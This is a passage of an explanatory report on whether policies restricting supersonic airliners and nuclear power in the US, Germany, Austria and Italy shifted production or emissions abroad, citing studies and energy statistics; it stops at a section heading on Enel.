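Some people in Britain and France suspected that the United States had sabotaged Concorde. If American policy did reduce foreign production of supersonic airliners, its effect was the opposite of moving production abroad.

The policy with the largest potential effect was the ban on civil supersonic flight over American land. Boeing's forecasts suggest that such a ban would remove more than half of the market, and Concorde had enough range to cross the United States. The FAA's rule took effect in April 1973, after Pan Am and TWA had withdrawn, but airlines had expected something like it for years. It would have applied equally to Boeing's 2707, and several European countries adopted similar bans.

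The ban did not apply to ocean routes, so it cannot explain why airlines declined to buy Concorde for them. The Tu-144 also failed on a route entirely over Soviet land, where the government allowed supersonic flight. This is weaker evidence, because the Tu-144 was less reliable than Concorde and Aeroflot did not choose its aircraft on commercial grounds.

The dispute over New York came too late to affect sales. In February 1976 the US transport secretary approved trial flights to New York and Washington. Flights to Washington began in May, but the Port Authority, which runs New York's main airports, refused to admit Concorde because of its noise. The airlines fought the decision in court and could not fly there until late 1977. According to Goebel, limits on night flights then halved how much they could use the aircraft on their best route. The dispute therefore increased the losses of the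 two state airlines. Its main cause was local, since people living near Kennedy airport had complained about jets since 1958 and Concorde was among the loudest.

The cancellation of the American 2707 could have either hurt or helped Concorde. Airlines had reserved SSTs partly because they feared their competitors would have them, and Pan Am's chairman called his Concorde options a "protective order". With the 2707 cancelled, an airline that turned down Concorde risked less. But a successful 2707 would have been faster and much larger than Concorde, and would probably have taken most of its customers.

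The British and French governments also had less reason to spend on a race after the Americans dropped out, but they kept spending. They had committed to Concorde in 1962, before the American programme existed, mainly to challenge America's lead in subsonic jets. Their agreement had the force of a treaty and no exit clause, which helped keep Britain in the project when a new government wanted to withdraw in 1964.

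The strongest American influence on Concorde's sales was probably the 747, which owed something to government money too. In the mid-1960s the US Air Force held a competition to design a new type of engine for a giant military transport. Pratt & Whitney lost, but developed its design into the 747's engine. American military spending may have done more to defeat the supersonic airliner than any American restriction on it.

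### Boeing's workers and its subsonic airliners

Estimates of the jobs lost when Congress cancelled the 2707 range from under 5,000 to 13,000, mainly because they count different groups. In December 1970 a Boeing spokesman said that 4,800 jobs in Seattle depended on the programme, which is consistent with NZPA-Reuter's report in March that Boeing might lay off up to 5,000 people. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, gives 7,500 for Boeing, perhaps because it includes other sites or support staff. Invention & Technology's figure of about 13,000 covers the whole country, including about 1,600 people at General Electric, the engine maker, and several thousand at subcontractors.

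These losses were a small part of the "Boeing Bust", the collapse in the company's employment between 1968 and 1971. Boeing laid off about 88,000 people over three years, so even the figure of 7,500 is less than a tenth of the total. Its Seattle workforce had already fallen from 101,000 to 55,000 by the end of 1970, before Congress ended the programme. The main causes of the layoffs were a recession and a shortage of airliner orders. In the year and a half after September 1970, Boeing sold only two 747s. There is no sign that the work on the 2707 moved to Europe, where Concorde already had its own engineers and factories.

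Cancellation may have helped Boeing. Putting the 2707 into production would have required another $2 billion to $2.5 billion from industry, when Boeing already owed its banks about $1.2 billion. Halaby, who had launched the programme, later said an American SST would have been a financial disaster for the manufacturer, the government and the airlines. Boeing instead concentrated on subsonic aircraft and recovered. In 1979 it took a record $12 billion in orders, and it eventually built more than 1,500 of its 747s.

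America did eventually lose its lead, as predicted, but in subsonic airliners. In 1978, more than 80% of the passenger aircraft in use outside the communist countries were American-made. Airbus, the European manufacturer founded around 1970, first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, the year Concorde retired. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* credits Concorde with teaching British and French companies to work together and keeping their industry alive, so the money may not have been entirely wasted. But Airbus succeeded largely because, unlike Concorde's makers, it consulted airlines before designing an aircraft and did not duplicate whole production lines in two countries. Its first president, Henri Ziegler, had dismissed Concorde in 1966 as a hastily launched prestige project.

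American supersonic research also continued after 1971. *Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985) describes a NASA programme that ran until 1981. NASA spent only about $10 million a year on the programme during the 1970s.

### The overland ban and new American projects

The ban on supersonic flight over American land has outlasted both foreign airliners. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal it, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks federal rules. The agency missed the deadline and did not publish a proposal until 2 July 2026, as DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) explains.

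The proposed rule would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. An aircraft could fly faster than sound if its boom raised the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). In the 1960s, engineers expected an SST's boom to raise it by about 2 pounds per square foot, some 18 times as much. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule. The agency must also set separate noise standards for take-off, landing and cruising, which the executive order calls for by mid-2027, according to Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026).

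The easiest way to meet the limit is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. The warmer air below then bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground, but this works only up to about Mach 1.3. NASA is trying another approach with the X-59, a long, thin research aircraft shaped to turn the boom into a quieter thump. It was making test flights in California in March 2026.

Overture, the main American airliner project, comes from the Colorado company Boom Supersonic and would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Under the proposed rule it would probably have to slow down over land, to about one and a half times the speed of an ordinary airliner. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), slightly more than the 2707 had reservations. Most of Boom's likewise leave the airline free to withdraw.

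Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and other large engine makers declined to join, so Boom is developing its own engine. Boom ran the engine's core for the first time in November 2026 (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026) and plans to start by using it in gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. Boom had aimed to have Overture ready in 2029, but in October 2026 Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said it would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

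## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany shut down its last three nuclear reactors on 15 April 2023. Unlike the American supersonic airliner, the reactors were finished and working, and customers still needed their electricity. In 2010 German reactors generated 140.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), 22% of the country's electricity, according to BDEW's *Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland* (2026), a data table from the energy industry's association. Unless Germans used less electricity, other German power stations or foreign ones had to replace this output.

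### From the first agreement to the last closure

In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Green Party, which had roots in the anti-nuclear movement. The reactors had unlimited licences with strong legal protection, so the government negotiated with their owners. The two sides announced a compromise in June 2000 and signed it a year later, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. Parliament wrote it into law in April 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce, equivalent to a working life of about 32 years.

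A later government under Angela Merkel kept the exit in principle but postponed it. In December 2010 parliament gave reactors that had started up by 1980 another eight years and newer ones another 14, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel's government suspended the seven oldest reactors for a safety review. An eighth was already off the grid, and none of the eight restarted. The review found German plants highly robust, according to BASE's *After Fukushima*, but an ethics commission advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. In August 2011 parliament cancelled the reactors' lifetime extension and set a closing date for every remaining reactor, the last at the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas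 deliveries in 2022, parliament let the final three run until April 2023.

### What replaced the lost electricity

Germany's net electricity exports tripled between 2010 and 2017, but over the same years coal became cheaper and Germany built many wind and solar plants. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would therefore be misleading about how the nuclear closures affected trade.

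*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how power plants would have run if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. Electricity suits this kind of estimate because plants respond to demand fairly predictably. The plants with the lowest running costs generate first, and more expensive ones join as demand rises. A reactor costs about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, far less than a coal or gas plant, so closing one brings more expensive plants into use.

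The economists trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly observations from 2015–2017. For each plant and hour, the model predicts how much of its capacity the plant will use. Its inputs include the plant's running cost, the weather, and the demand not met by wind, solar and other renewables. The model treats each cross-border power connection as another plant, with negative output when Germany exports.

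Jarvis and colleagues then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once under actual conditions and once as if the closed reactors were still running, at 80% of capacity on average. The second run therefore left less demand for the other plants. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures. On data kept out of its training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual averages. The annual figure matters more here because the main results are annual.

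The closures removed 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, and the model estimates that these sources replaced it:

| Source | Change per year (TWh) | Share of lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54% |
| Lignite (brown coal) | +6.1 | 11% |
| Natural gas | +8.3 | 16% |
| Oil | +0.4 | 1% |
| Net imports | +10.2 | 19% |

About two-thirds of the replacement electricity therefore came from German coal and less than a fifth from abroad. The foreign share was mostly electricity that Germany stopped exporting, because the country remained a net exporter throughout the period.

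The displacement rate for nuclear power itself was lower still. It would have been 19% if foreign reactors had supplied all the extra imports, but reactors are so cheap to run that they usually generate as much as they can anyway. Neighbouring countries probably met most of the extra demand with coal and gas. Nuclear generation therefore hardly moved abroad, and Germany produced more of its own electricity from dirtier sources.

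### The cost in deaths and money

Burning more coal and gas raised German carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13% of what power plants would otherwise have emitted. It also released more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution killed 1,142 people a year, and that hard coal caused about 80% of these deaths.

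The estimated total cost is $12.2 billion a year. Deaths account for $8.7 billion, valued at $7.9 million each. Climate damage adds $1.8 billion, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and higher operating costs add $1.6 billion. The estimated benefit of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents is $0.2 billion.

The number of deaths is uncertain. A second calculation, based on air-quality monitor readings, gave 493 a year. The economists prefer the higher figure because the second calculation counted only people living within 20 km of a fossil-fuel plant, about 7.5% of the population, and pollution travels much farther. The total cost also depends heavily on the value placed on a life. With an OECD value of about $3 million, it falls to $6.4 billion.

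Accident risk is unlikely to reverse the result. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the phase-out's benefits would equal its costs only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance, over 21 years, of an accident as expensive as Fukushima. That is far above any serious estimate, though a voter might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

These are the costs of the 2011 decision, measured against a scenario in which the 2010 lifetime extension stayed in force. They are not the costs of the nuclear exit that Germany adopted in 2002. Seven of the eight reactors that stopped in March 2011 dated from the 1970s, and most would soon have used up their original quotas, so the closures came only a few years earlier than they would have under the 2002 law.

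The estimate also fell before publication. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), the journal version of the same study, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), one of the economists describes a study period extended to 2019 and an allowance for renewable plants that Germany built faster because of the exit. Neither the allowance nor the change of currency seems enough to explain the whole reduction. At 2017 exchange rates, $12.2 billion was about €10.8 billion, and a similar allowance in the working paper lowered the total by only $1.8 billion. Deaths made up most of the original figure, so a lower estimate of the harm from air pollution probably explains much of the rest. In both versions, the main finding is that coal and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity and air pollution caused most of the cost.

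### Did renewables fill the gap?

Defenders of the exit point to a longer period, over which coal declined along with nuclear power. BDEW's figures, in TWh, show how the German supply changed:

| | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 140.6 | 97.3 | 76.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Coal and lignite | 262.9 | 288.2 | 241.3 | 179.9 | 104.0 |
| Natural gas | 88.8 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
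| Renewables | 105.5 | 153.0 | 216.6 | 253.8 | 288.6 |
| Net imports | −17.7 | −33.8 | −55.0 | −28.3 | +17.8 |
| Total consumption | 608.8 | 599.1 | 592.2 | 542.8 | 517.2 |

Renewable output grew by 183 TWh between 2010 and 2025, more than the reactors had ever produced in a year. Coal output fell by 60%. By 2013, when coal output was still rising, renewable output had already grown by more than nuclear output had fallen.

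These figures are compatible with the finding that coal replaced the reactors. If Germany had kept its reactors and built the same wind and solar plants, those plants would have replaced coal sooner. Renewables replaced the reactors only to the extent that Germany built more of them because of the exit.

The nuclear exit probably did lead Germany to build some additional renewables. In 2010 the government planned to get at least 30% of the country's electricity from renewables by 2020, and after Fukushima it raised the target to 35%. In their working paper, Jarvis and colleagues treated the difference between the targets, about 30 TWh a year by the end of their study period, as a result of the closures. Coal and gas still replaced most of the lost output. A defender of the exit could argue that it began to influence renewables much earlier, because the government that negotiated the closures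 also introduced generous subsidies for renewables in 2000. Some voters might not have supported those subsidies if nuclear power had remained an alternative, but nobody has found a way to test this.

WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, takes the opposite position in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). It blames the exit for 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026, an average of about 63 million tonnes a year, well above the 36 million that Jarvis and colleagues estimated. Some of the difference is reasonable, since Germany has closed seven more reactors since 2017. But the longer the period, the less plausible it is that governments would have built exactly the same renewable plants without the exit.

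Germany's electricity trade changed most around the final reactor closures. The country went from net exports of 28.3 TWh in 2022 to net imports of 24.2 TWh in 2024. The last reactors had produced 34.7 TWh in 2022, so their closure could explain much of this 52.5 TWh swing, but not all of it. German coal-fired generation also fell by 74 TWh over the same two years, and French reactors recovered from a wave of repairs that had forced France to import electricity in 2022.

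Germany often imports electricity because it is cheaper abroad at the time, even though German coal and gas plants could meet the demand. In 2025 most of its imports came from Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to *German Public Electricity Generation in 2025* (2026) by the solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE. France supplied 11.2 TWh from plants it already had. Even if all of this electricity was nuclear, it equalled only 8% of what German reactors produced in 2010.

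The deficit has since nearly disappeared. In the first nine months of 2026, Germany exported 48.8 TWh and imported 49.2 TWh (Maksimenko (2026), *Deutschlands Stromexporte legen deutlich zu*). But Germany still burns coal that reactors could have replaced. In the third quarter, coal output rose by 15.8% from a year earlier while expensive gas lost ground, even though renewables supplied 65.4% of the electricity fed into the grid, a record for a third quarter (Clean Energy Wire (2026), *German renewable power share hits third-quarter high, but coal output also up*).

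### Why the European cap offsets part of the emissions

The EU's Emissions Trading System has capped carbon emissions from power stations and large factories, including Germany's, since 2005. A plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the cap fixes how many allowances the EU issues. Companies can trade allowances or save them for later. When German plants burn more coal, they need more allowances, which leaves fewer for everyone else. The price rises until plants elsewhere cut their emissions by the same amount. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

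Suppose the cap is 1,000 million tonnes, of which German power plants emit 280 million and all other plants 720 million. Germany closes reactors, and its power plants' emissions rise by 36 million tonnes, to 316 million. The other plants have allowances for only 684 million, and the total stays at 1,000 million.

In practice the offset was slower and incomplete. By 2013 companies had saved about two billion allowances, mainly because the recession had reduced industrial output. German plants could use some of this surplus without forcing other companies to cut emissions until allowances ran short.

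A rule change then weakened the later offset too. From 2019, as long as the surplus of allowances was large, the EU withheld allowances equal to 24% of the surplus from the next year's auctions and placed them in a *market stability reserve*. From 2023 it cancelled most of the allowances in the reserve, so some unused allowances no longer led to later emissions. The economist Grischa Perino described the new rules in 2018 as a temporary puncture in the waterbed.

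In the example, suppose the surplus is large and 36 million more allowances would have gone unused if the reactors had stayed open. The reserve would have removed 24% of the remaining allowances each year, taking 8.6 million in the first year, 6.6 million in the second and 5.0 million in the third, or about 20 million in all. If the EU had then cancelled those 20 million, nobody could have used them. German coal plants use all 36 million instead, so total EU emissions end up 20 million tonnes higher. The increase would be 36 million tonnes without a cap and zero with a fixed cap.

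The reserve started after the period that Jarvis and colleagues first studied, but it still matters for the emissions of those years because companies could carry unused allowances forward. The climate cost of the exit is therefore probably lower than German emissions alone suggest, though above zero. Governments may also agree to a looser cap in the next round of negotiations if more German coal makes allowances expensive.

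The cap does not cover the pollutants responsible for most of the estimated deaths. People living near German coal plants breathed the extra smoke regardless of total carbon emissions. If the higher allowance price made Polish or Czech plants burn less coal, some people there would have breathed cleaner air, a benefit the German estimates leave out.

### Siemens and German reactor engineering

The companies that designed and built Germany's reactors could work anywhere, unlike the owners, who could not move their plants. The most important of these companies was Siemens, whose subsidiary Kraftwerk Union built most of the country's large reactors. German utilities placed their last orders in the early 1980s, and the final reactor began operating in 1989, more than a decade before the agreement with the Schröder government.

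With no customers at home, Siemens began designing a new reactor, later called the EPR, with the French manufacturer Framatome in 1989. In 2001 the two companies merged their nuclear businesses, and Siemens kept 34%. EPRs have since gone into operation in Finland, France and China. The partnership began during a long shortage of orders across much of the Western world, and the German market had already disappeared when the country banned new reactors in 2002. The ban therefore does not seem to have displaced the work, even though German engineers contributed to reactors abroad while their own country was giving up nuclear power.

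Siemens announced in 2009 that it would leave the French partnership and work with the Russian state company Rosatom instead. It dropped that plan in 2011. In September its chief executive, Peter Löscher, said that Siemens would no longer build nuclear power stations anywhere, citing the position of German society and politics. It continued to sell equipment such as steam turbines, which coal and gas plants also use. The domestic restriction led Siemens to withdraw from foreign projects as well, rather than move its nuclear work abroad. The effect on the number of reactors was probably small, because Rosatom went on building them with other suppliers.

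Many of the engineers stayed in Germany. The former Siemens nuclear business is still in Erlangen, Bavaria, now as part of Framatome, and it services and equips reactors in other countries. German factories, which the phase-out does not cover, also still enrich uranium and make reactor fuel for export. Urenco, whose German shareholders are the utilities E.ON and RWE, owns one of these factories. In November the federal government wanted to take a stake in Urenco, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026).

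### The pebble-bed reactor

One German design reached commercial operation in China. In a *pebble-bed reactor*, the uranium sits inside graphite balls about the size of tennis balls, and helium flowing between them carries away the heat. A small reactor of this type can lose enough heat through its walls to avoid a meltdown even if its cooling system fails. Rudolf Schulten developed the design, and an experimental reactor at the Jülich research centre in western Germany ran from 1967 to 1988.

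A much larger reactor of the same type, the THTR-300 in Hamm, began supplying electricity in 1985 and closed in 1989. It had technical faults, high costs and uncertain funding. It also released some radioactive dust in May 1986, days after the Chernobyl disaster, which turned local opinion against it. Siemens meanwhile designed a smaller version, the HTR-Modul, but found no German buyer.

The knowledge reached China mainly through people. Chinese engineers came to Jülich and nearby Aachen around 1980, while the German programme was still active. One of them, Wang Dazhong, earned his doctorate in Aachen in 1982 and later led reactor research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua began building a small test reactor modelled on the HTR-Modul in 1995, with German technical help, and started it up in December 2000. China then built a demonstration plant at Shidao Bay, with two reactors driving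 one turbine of about 210 megawatts. It connected the plant to the grid in 2021 and began commercial operation in 2023.

Most of the transfer therefore took place before the 2002 law, and all of it long before Fukushima. Germany's earlier decision to abandon pebble-bed reactors could have encouraged the transfer, because companies with no domestic customers had more reason to sell what they knew. South Africa also obtained rights to the German technology in the 1990s, but gave up its project in 2010 without building a reactor. But China's interest began before Germany abandoned the reactors, and China might have learned more if the German programme had continued. Similarly, the study by Moretti and colleagues finds that public research in one country raises research in others. The plant at Shidao Bay is also small, with about 1% of the nuclear capacity Germany had in early 2011.

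### Other countries and Germany's position today

There is little sign that other countries built more reactors because Germany closed its own. A new reactor takes a decade or more to plan and build, so a foreign investor would need to be confident that Germany would buy the electricity many years later. Most reactors built since 2011 are in China, which does not sell electricity to Germany. German subsidies for wind and solar may have discouraged neighbouring countries from building reactors, because cheap surplus power from Germany lowers the price at which their reactors can sell electricity.

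Some countries made similar decisions, but they had their own reasons. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, a year after Germany, when Greens were in government there too. Switzerland announced its exit in May 2011, a few days before Merkel's government settled on its final plan. Fukushima influenced both the Swiss and German governments, so it is difficult to say how much one influenced the other.

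Germany's exit may once have served as a model for other countries, but it no longer seems to, and several have since reversed course. South Korea put its phase-out on hold, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes pro-nuclear parties as likely to lead in Spain and treats Germany as the main open question.

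Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but his coalition, which includes the Social Democrats, does not appear to have adopted any plan to restart reactors. German law still prohibits licences for new commercial reactors (BASE's *Nuclear installations in Germany*). In June, former plant managers and nuclear experts wrote to the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)), though dismantling makes it harder every year.

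## Nuclear power in Italy and Austria

Austria and Italy gave up nuclear power decades before Germany did. Austrians voted in 1978 not to start their only nuclear power station, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 after a referendum. Both countries buy electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors, so critics say they moved nuclear power across the border. Nuclear generation did move abroad if the neighbours built reactors, or kept old ones open, to supply Austria and Italy. If those reactors would have run anyway, the imports only redirected their output.

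### The Austrian referendum

Austria planned three nuclear power stations and began building the first in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. The 692-megawatt reactor was to supply about a tenth of the country's electricity. As opposition grew, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky held a referendum on 5 November 1978 on whether to start the finished plant. Voters rejected the proposal by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, with 50.5% against.

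Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, and some conservatives who favoured nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed in office, and in December 1978 parliament passed an ordinary law banning the production of electricity by nuclear fission. Parliament made the ban part of the constitution in 1999, and the IEA's *Energy Policy Review Austria 2026* (2026) dates it from that year rather than 1978.

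The plant had cost 5.2 billion schillings, about €1.4 billion in today's money. Austrian utilities then built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr, where they could use the power lines intended for the reactor. It opened in 1987 with a capacity of 757 megawatts, slightly more than Zwentendorf's. Austria also continued to build dams on the Danube, and until about 2000 it usually exported more electricity than it imported. At first, therefore, domestic coal and hydropower plants replaced most of the reactor's planned output.

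### Austria's imports by country

Austria has mostly been a net importer since then. Oesterreichs Energie's *Stromstatistik 2026* (2026), a set of statistics from the electricity industry's association, gives these figures for 2025 in TWh:

| | Imports | Exports | Net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Czech Republic | 9.1 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Switzerland | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Hungary | 0.8 | 4.9 | −4.1 |
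| Slovenia | 0.4 | 6.1 | −5.6 |
| Italy | 0.1 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Liechtenstein | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 25.7 | 21.6 | 4.1 |

Net imports were about 6% of the 71.5 TWh that Austria consumed, excluding pumped storage. The balance depends heavily on rainfall. In 2024, when rivers were full, Austria had net exports of 6.8 TWh, but hydropower output then fell by a quarter.

The table shows physical flows, which meters record at the border. Electricity spreads across all the lines between power stations and users, whatever the contracts specify. If a German company sells electricity to a customer in Slovenia, some of it crosses Austria, and the statistics count that part as an import from Germany and an export to Slovenia. Grid operators also record the deliveries that traders schedule. APG (2026), which runs most of Austria's high-voltage grid, reported net imports of 5.4 TWh in 2025 based on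 scheduled deliveries.

Neither measure shows how much of the electricity is nuclear. *German Electricity Imports per Country and per Type, 2021-2025*, a dataset that compares several methods of tracing electricity, notes that no method is uniquely correct. One common method, flow tracing, assumes that a country's own generation and imports mix evenly, and that its exports have the same composition as this mix. Using this method, Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* for Austria puts nuclear power at 6.2% of Austrian electricity consumption in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2024. The 2025 share comes to roughly 4 TWh, compared with the 4.8 TWh that Zwentendorf would have produced in a year at 80% of capacity.

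Flow tracing estimates the average mix of Austria's imports, so it does not show that Austrian customers keep foreign reactors running. Displacement depends on which power stations produce more when Austria buys more. As in the German case, these are usually coal or gas plants, not reactors. Jan Palaščák, a Czech energy entrepreneur, links his country's surplus to the many coal plants still operating there (oEnergetice's *Czech electricity exports rose last year after years of decline*).

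Austria's decision also did not cause the Czech reactors to be built. Communist Czechoslovakia planned them to supply its own industry, and work on the first Czech station, Dukovany, began in 1974, before the Austrian referendum. Exports add to the owner's income, but customers at home or in Germany would have bought the reactors' cheap electricity. For nuclear power itself, Austria's displacement rate is therefore probably close to zero.

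### Labels without nuclear power

Gerhard Christiner, the head of APG, acknowledged in an interview reported by Brussels Signal (2026) that Austria's winter imports contain some nuclear power and will continue to. Yet the official labels on Austrian electricity show none. The labels rely on *guarantees of origin*, certificates that a generator receives for each megawatt-hour it produces and can sell separately from the electricity. A supplier can buy electricity on the exchange, buy a certificate from a Norwegian dam for each megawatt-hour, and label the electricity as hydropower.

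Austrian suppliers could once sell electricity of unknown origin, which was labelled with an average mix of sources. According to the environmental group GLOBAL 2000, that mix was 35% nuclear in 2011. The government decided in 2012 to act against nuclear imports, and from 2015 suppliers needed certificates for all the electricity they sold to consumers. E-Control's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), the energy regulator's annual report, says suppliers used no nuclear certificates for 2024. About 87% of the certificates were for renewable electricity and 13% for fossil fuels.

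The supplier GEN-I's electricity label for 2025 (*Stromkennzeichnung*) reports zero radioactive waste. Only 19% of GEN-I's certificates came from Austria, while 48% came from the Netherlands and 14% from France.

The system gives the owners of dams and wind farms some extra income. It hardly affects reactors, because their owners can sell electricity to Austria without the certificates. The nuclear share then appears on paper in another country. Since December 2025, suppliers have also had to disclose to what extent they buy electricity and certificates together (JUSLINE's *§ 86 ElWG Stromkennzeichnung*). This tells customers more about the contracts, but not which power stations supplied the grid.

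### Austria's campaigns against foreign reactors

Austria has also tried to stop its neighbours from using nuclear power. If it had succeeded, its displacement rate would have been negative. The longest dispute is over Temelín, a Czech station with two reactors about 50 km from the border. Protesters blocked border crossings when the first reactor started in 2000. Austria had unusual influence because the Czech Republic needed its consent to join the EU. In agreements in 2000 and 2001, the Czech Republic accepted extra safety measures and Austria let the membership negotiations continue. About 915,000 Austrians then signed a petition calling for a veto of Czech membership unless Temelín closed, but the government did not use its veto, and both reactors still operate.

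The province of Upper Austria, which owns land near the border, sued the plant's owner, ČEZ, under the law on nuisance between neighbours. Austrian law protected plants from such suits only if Austrian authorities had approved them. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this discriminated against a plant with a valid Czech licence.

ČEZ cancelled a tender for two more reactors at Temelín in 2014, after the Czech government refused to guarantee the price of their electricity. The next year the Upper Austrian government listed the stalled Temelín expansion and the closure of eight reactors in Europe as successes of its anti-nuclear policy (Land Oberösterreich, 2015). One of the eight was Isar 1, which Germany shut after the Fukushima accident, so it is doubtful how much credit the province deserves. In 2025 the Czech Republic ordered two new reactors for Dukovany from a South Korean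 company.

In 2014 the European Commission allowed Britain to guarantee a price for electricity from Hinkley Point C, a new nuclear station in south-west England. Austria challenged the decision in the EU's courts, arguing that nuclear power was not a common European interest that could justify state aid. It lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020, when the Court of Justice confirmed that member states may choose their own energy sources. The French utility EDF had already committed to building the station in 2016.

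A second case concerned the EU taxonomy, a list for investors of activities that count as environmentally sustainable. The Commission added nuclear power in 2022, subject to conditions. Austria sued that October, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

Most of Austria's provinces objected to Paks II, a Russian-designed nuclear station in Hungary, during the cross-border environmental review (Wiener Umweltanwaltschaft, *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme*, 2015). In September 2025 Austria won a case at the Court of Justice, which annulled the Commission's approval of Hungary's aid for the station because the Commission had not properly checked whether Hungary could give the contract to a Russian company without a tender. The judgment was about procurement, not nuclear power, and Hungary's government said that work would continue.

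These campaigns won safety improvements at Temelín and may have slowed some projects or made them riskier for investors. But they did not clearly cause the cancellation or closure of any foreign reactor.

### Italy's two votes

Italy had built four power reactors, and the three still in use in 1986 produced less than 5% of the country's electricity. On 8 November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three nuclear questions. Majorities of about 72% to 81% voted to take away the government's power to choose sites when regions failed to do so, end payments to municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and bar the state utility, Enel, from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing reactors.

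The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 all the reactors had closed permanently. It also halted work at Montalto di Castro, north-west of Rome, where two reactors of 982 megawatts each were about 80% complete. Enel built a large fossil-fuel power station on the site instead.

In 2008, Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to reverse the decision, planning up to ten reactors to supply about a quarter of Italy's electricity. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters chose to repeal the law that allowed the reactors.

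### Italian imports, gas and prices

Italy consumed 311 TWh of electricity in 2025 and met 15% of that, about 47 TWh, with net imports, according to Enerdata's *Italian power generation rose by 2% in 2025 to 268 TWh*. In 2024 net imports were about 51 TWh, of which 22 TWh came from France and most of the rest from Switzerland. Switzerland generates more than a third of its electricity in nuclear reactors and also passes on French power.

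Italy imports so much electricity because its own is expensive. The average wholesale price in 2025 was €115.94 per megawatt-hour, which the market operator GME attributes largely to gas. The price was €101.69 in Switzerland and €61.07 in France, according to the German data service SMARD. The cross-border lines cannot carry enough French electricity to close the price gap.

The closures of 1987–1990 explain only part of this. If Caorso, the largest of the old reactors, and both units at Montalto were running at 80% of capacity, they would produce about 20 TWh a year, which is 6% of Italian consumption and less than half of net imports. Italy would burn less gas, but gas plants would still set the price in many hours. A larger nuclear programme would have lowered prices more, but Italy had struggled to find sites even before Chernobyl.

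Recent figures suggest that imports mostly replace gas-fired generation in Italy. When net imports fell by 8% in 2025, output from Italian thermal plants, which burn mainly gas, rose by nearly 5%. Imports also made the electricity Italians used about 14% less carbon-intensive than the electricity Italy generated, based on Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* for Italy.

France adopted its large nuclear programme in 1974, after the first oil crisis, and had ordered almost all of the reactors by the time Italians voted, so it did not build them to supply Italy. French planners had overestimated demand, which left EDF with surplus electricity to sell in the late 1980s, just as Italy was giving up its own reactors. France then built few new reactors, even though neighbouring Italy was a reliable customer.

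Italian demand probably raises French nuclear output somewhat. France has so many reactors that EDF often reduces the output of some when demand is low, and exports at those times let them generate more. Export income also gives France more reason to keep old reactors open, although it closed its two oldest in 2020. Italy's displacement rate for nuclear power is therefore probably above zero, but nearly all of the increase would come from reactors that France built for itself.

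### Enel's reactors abroad

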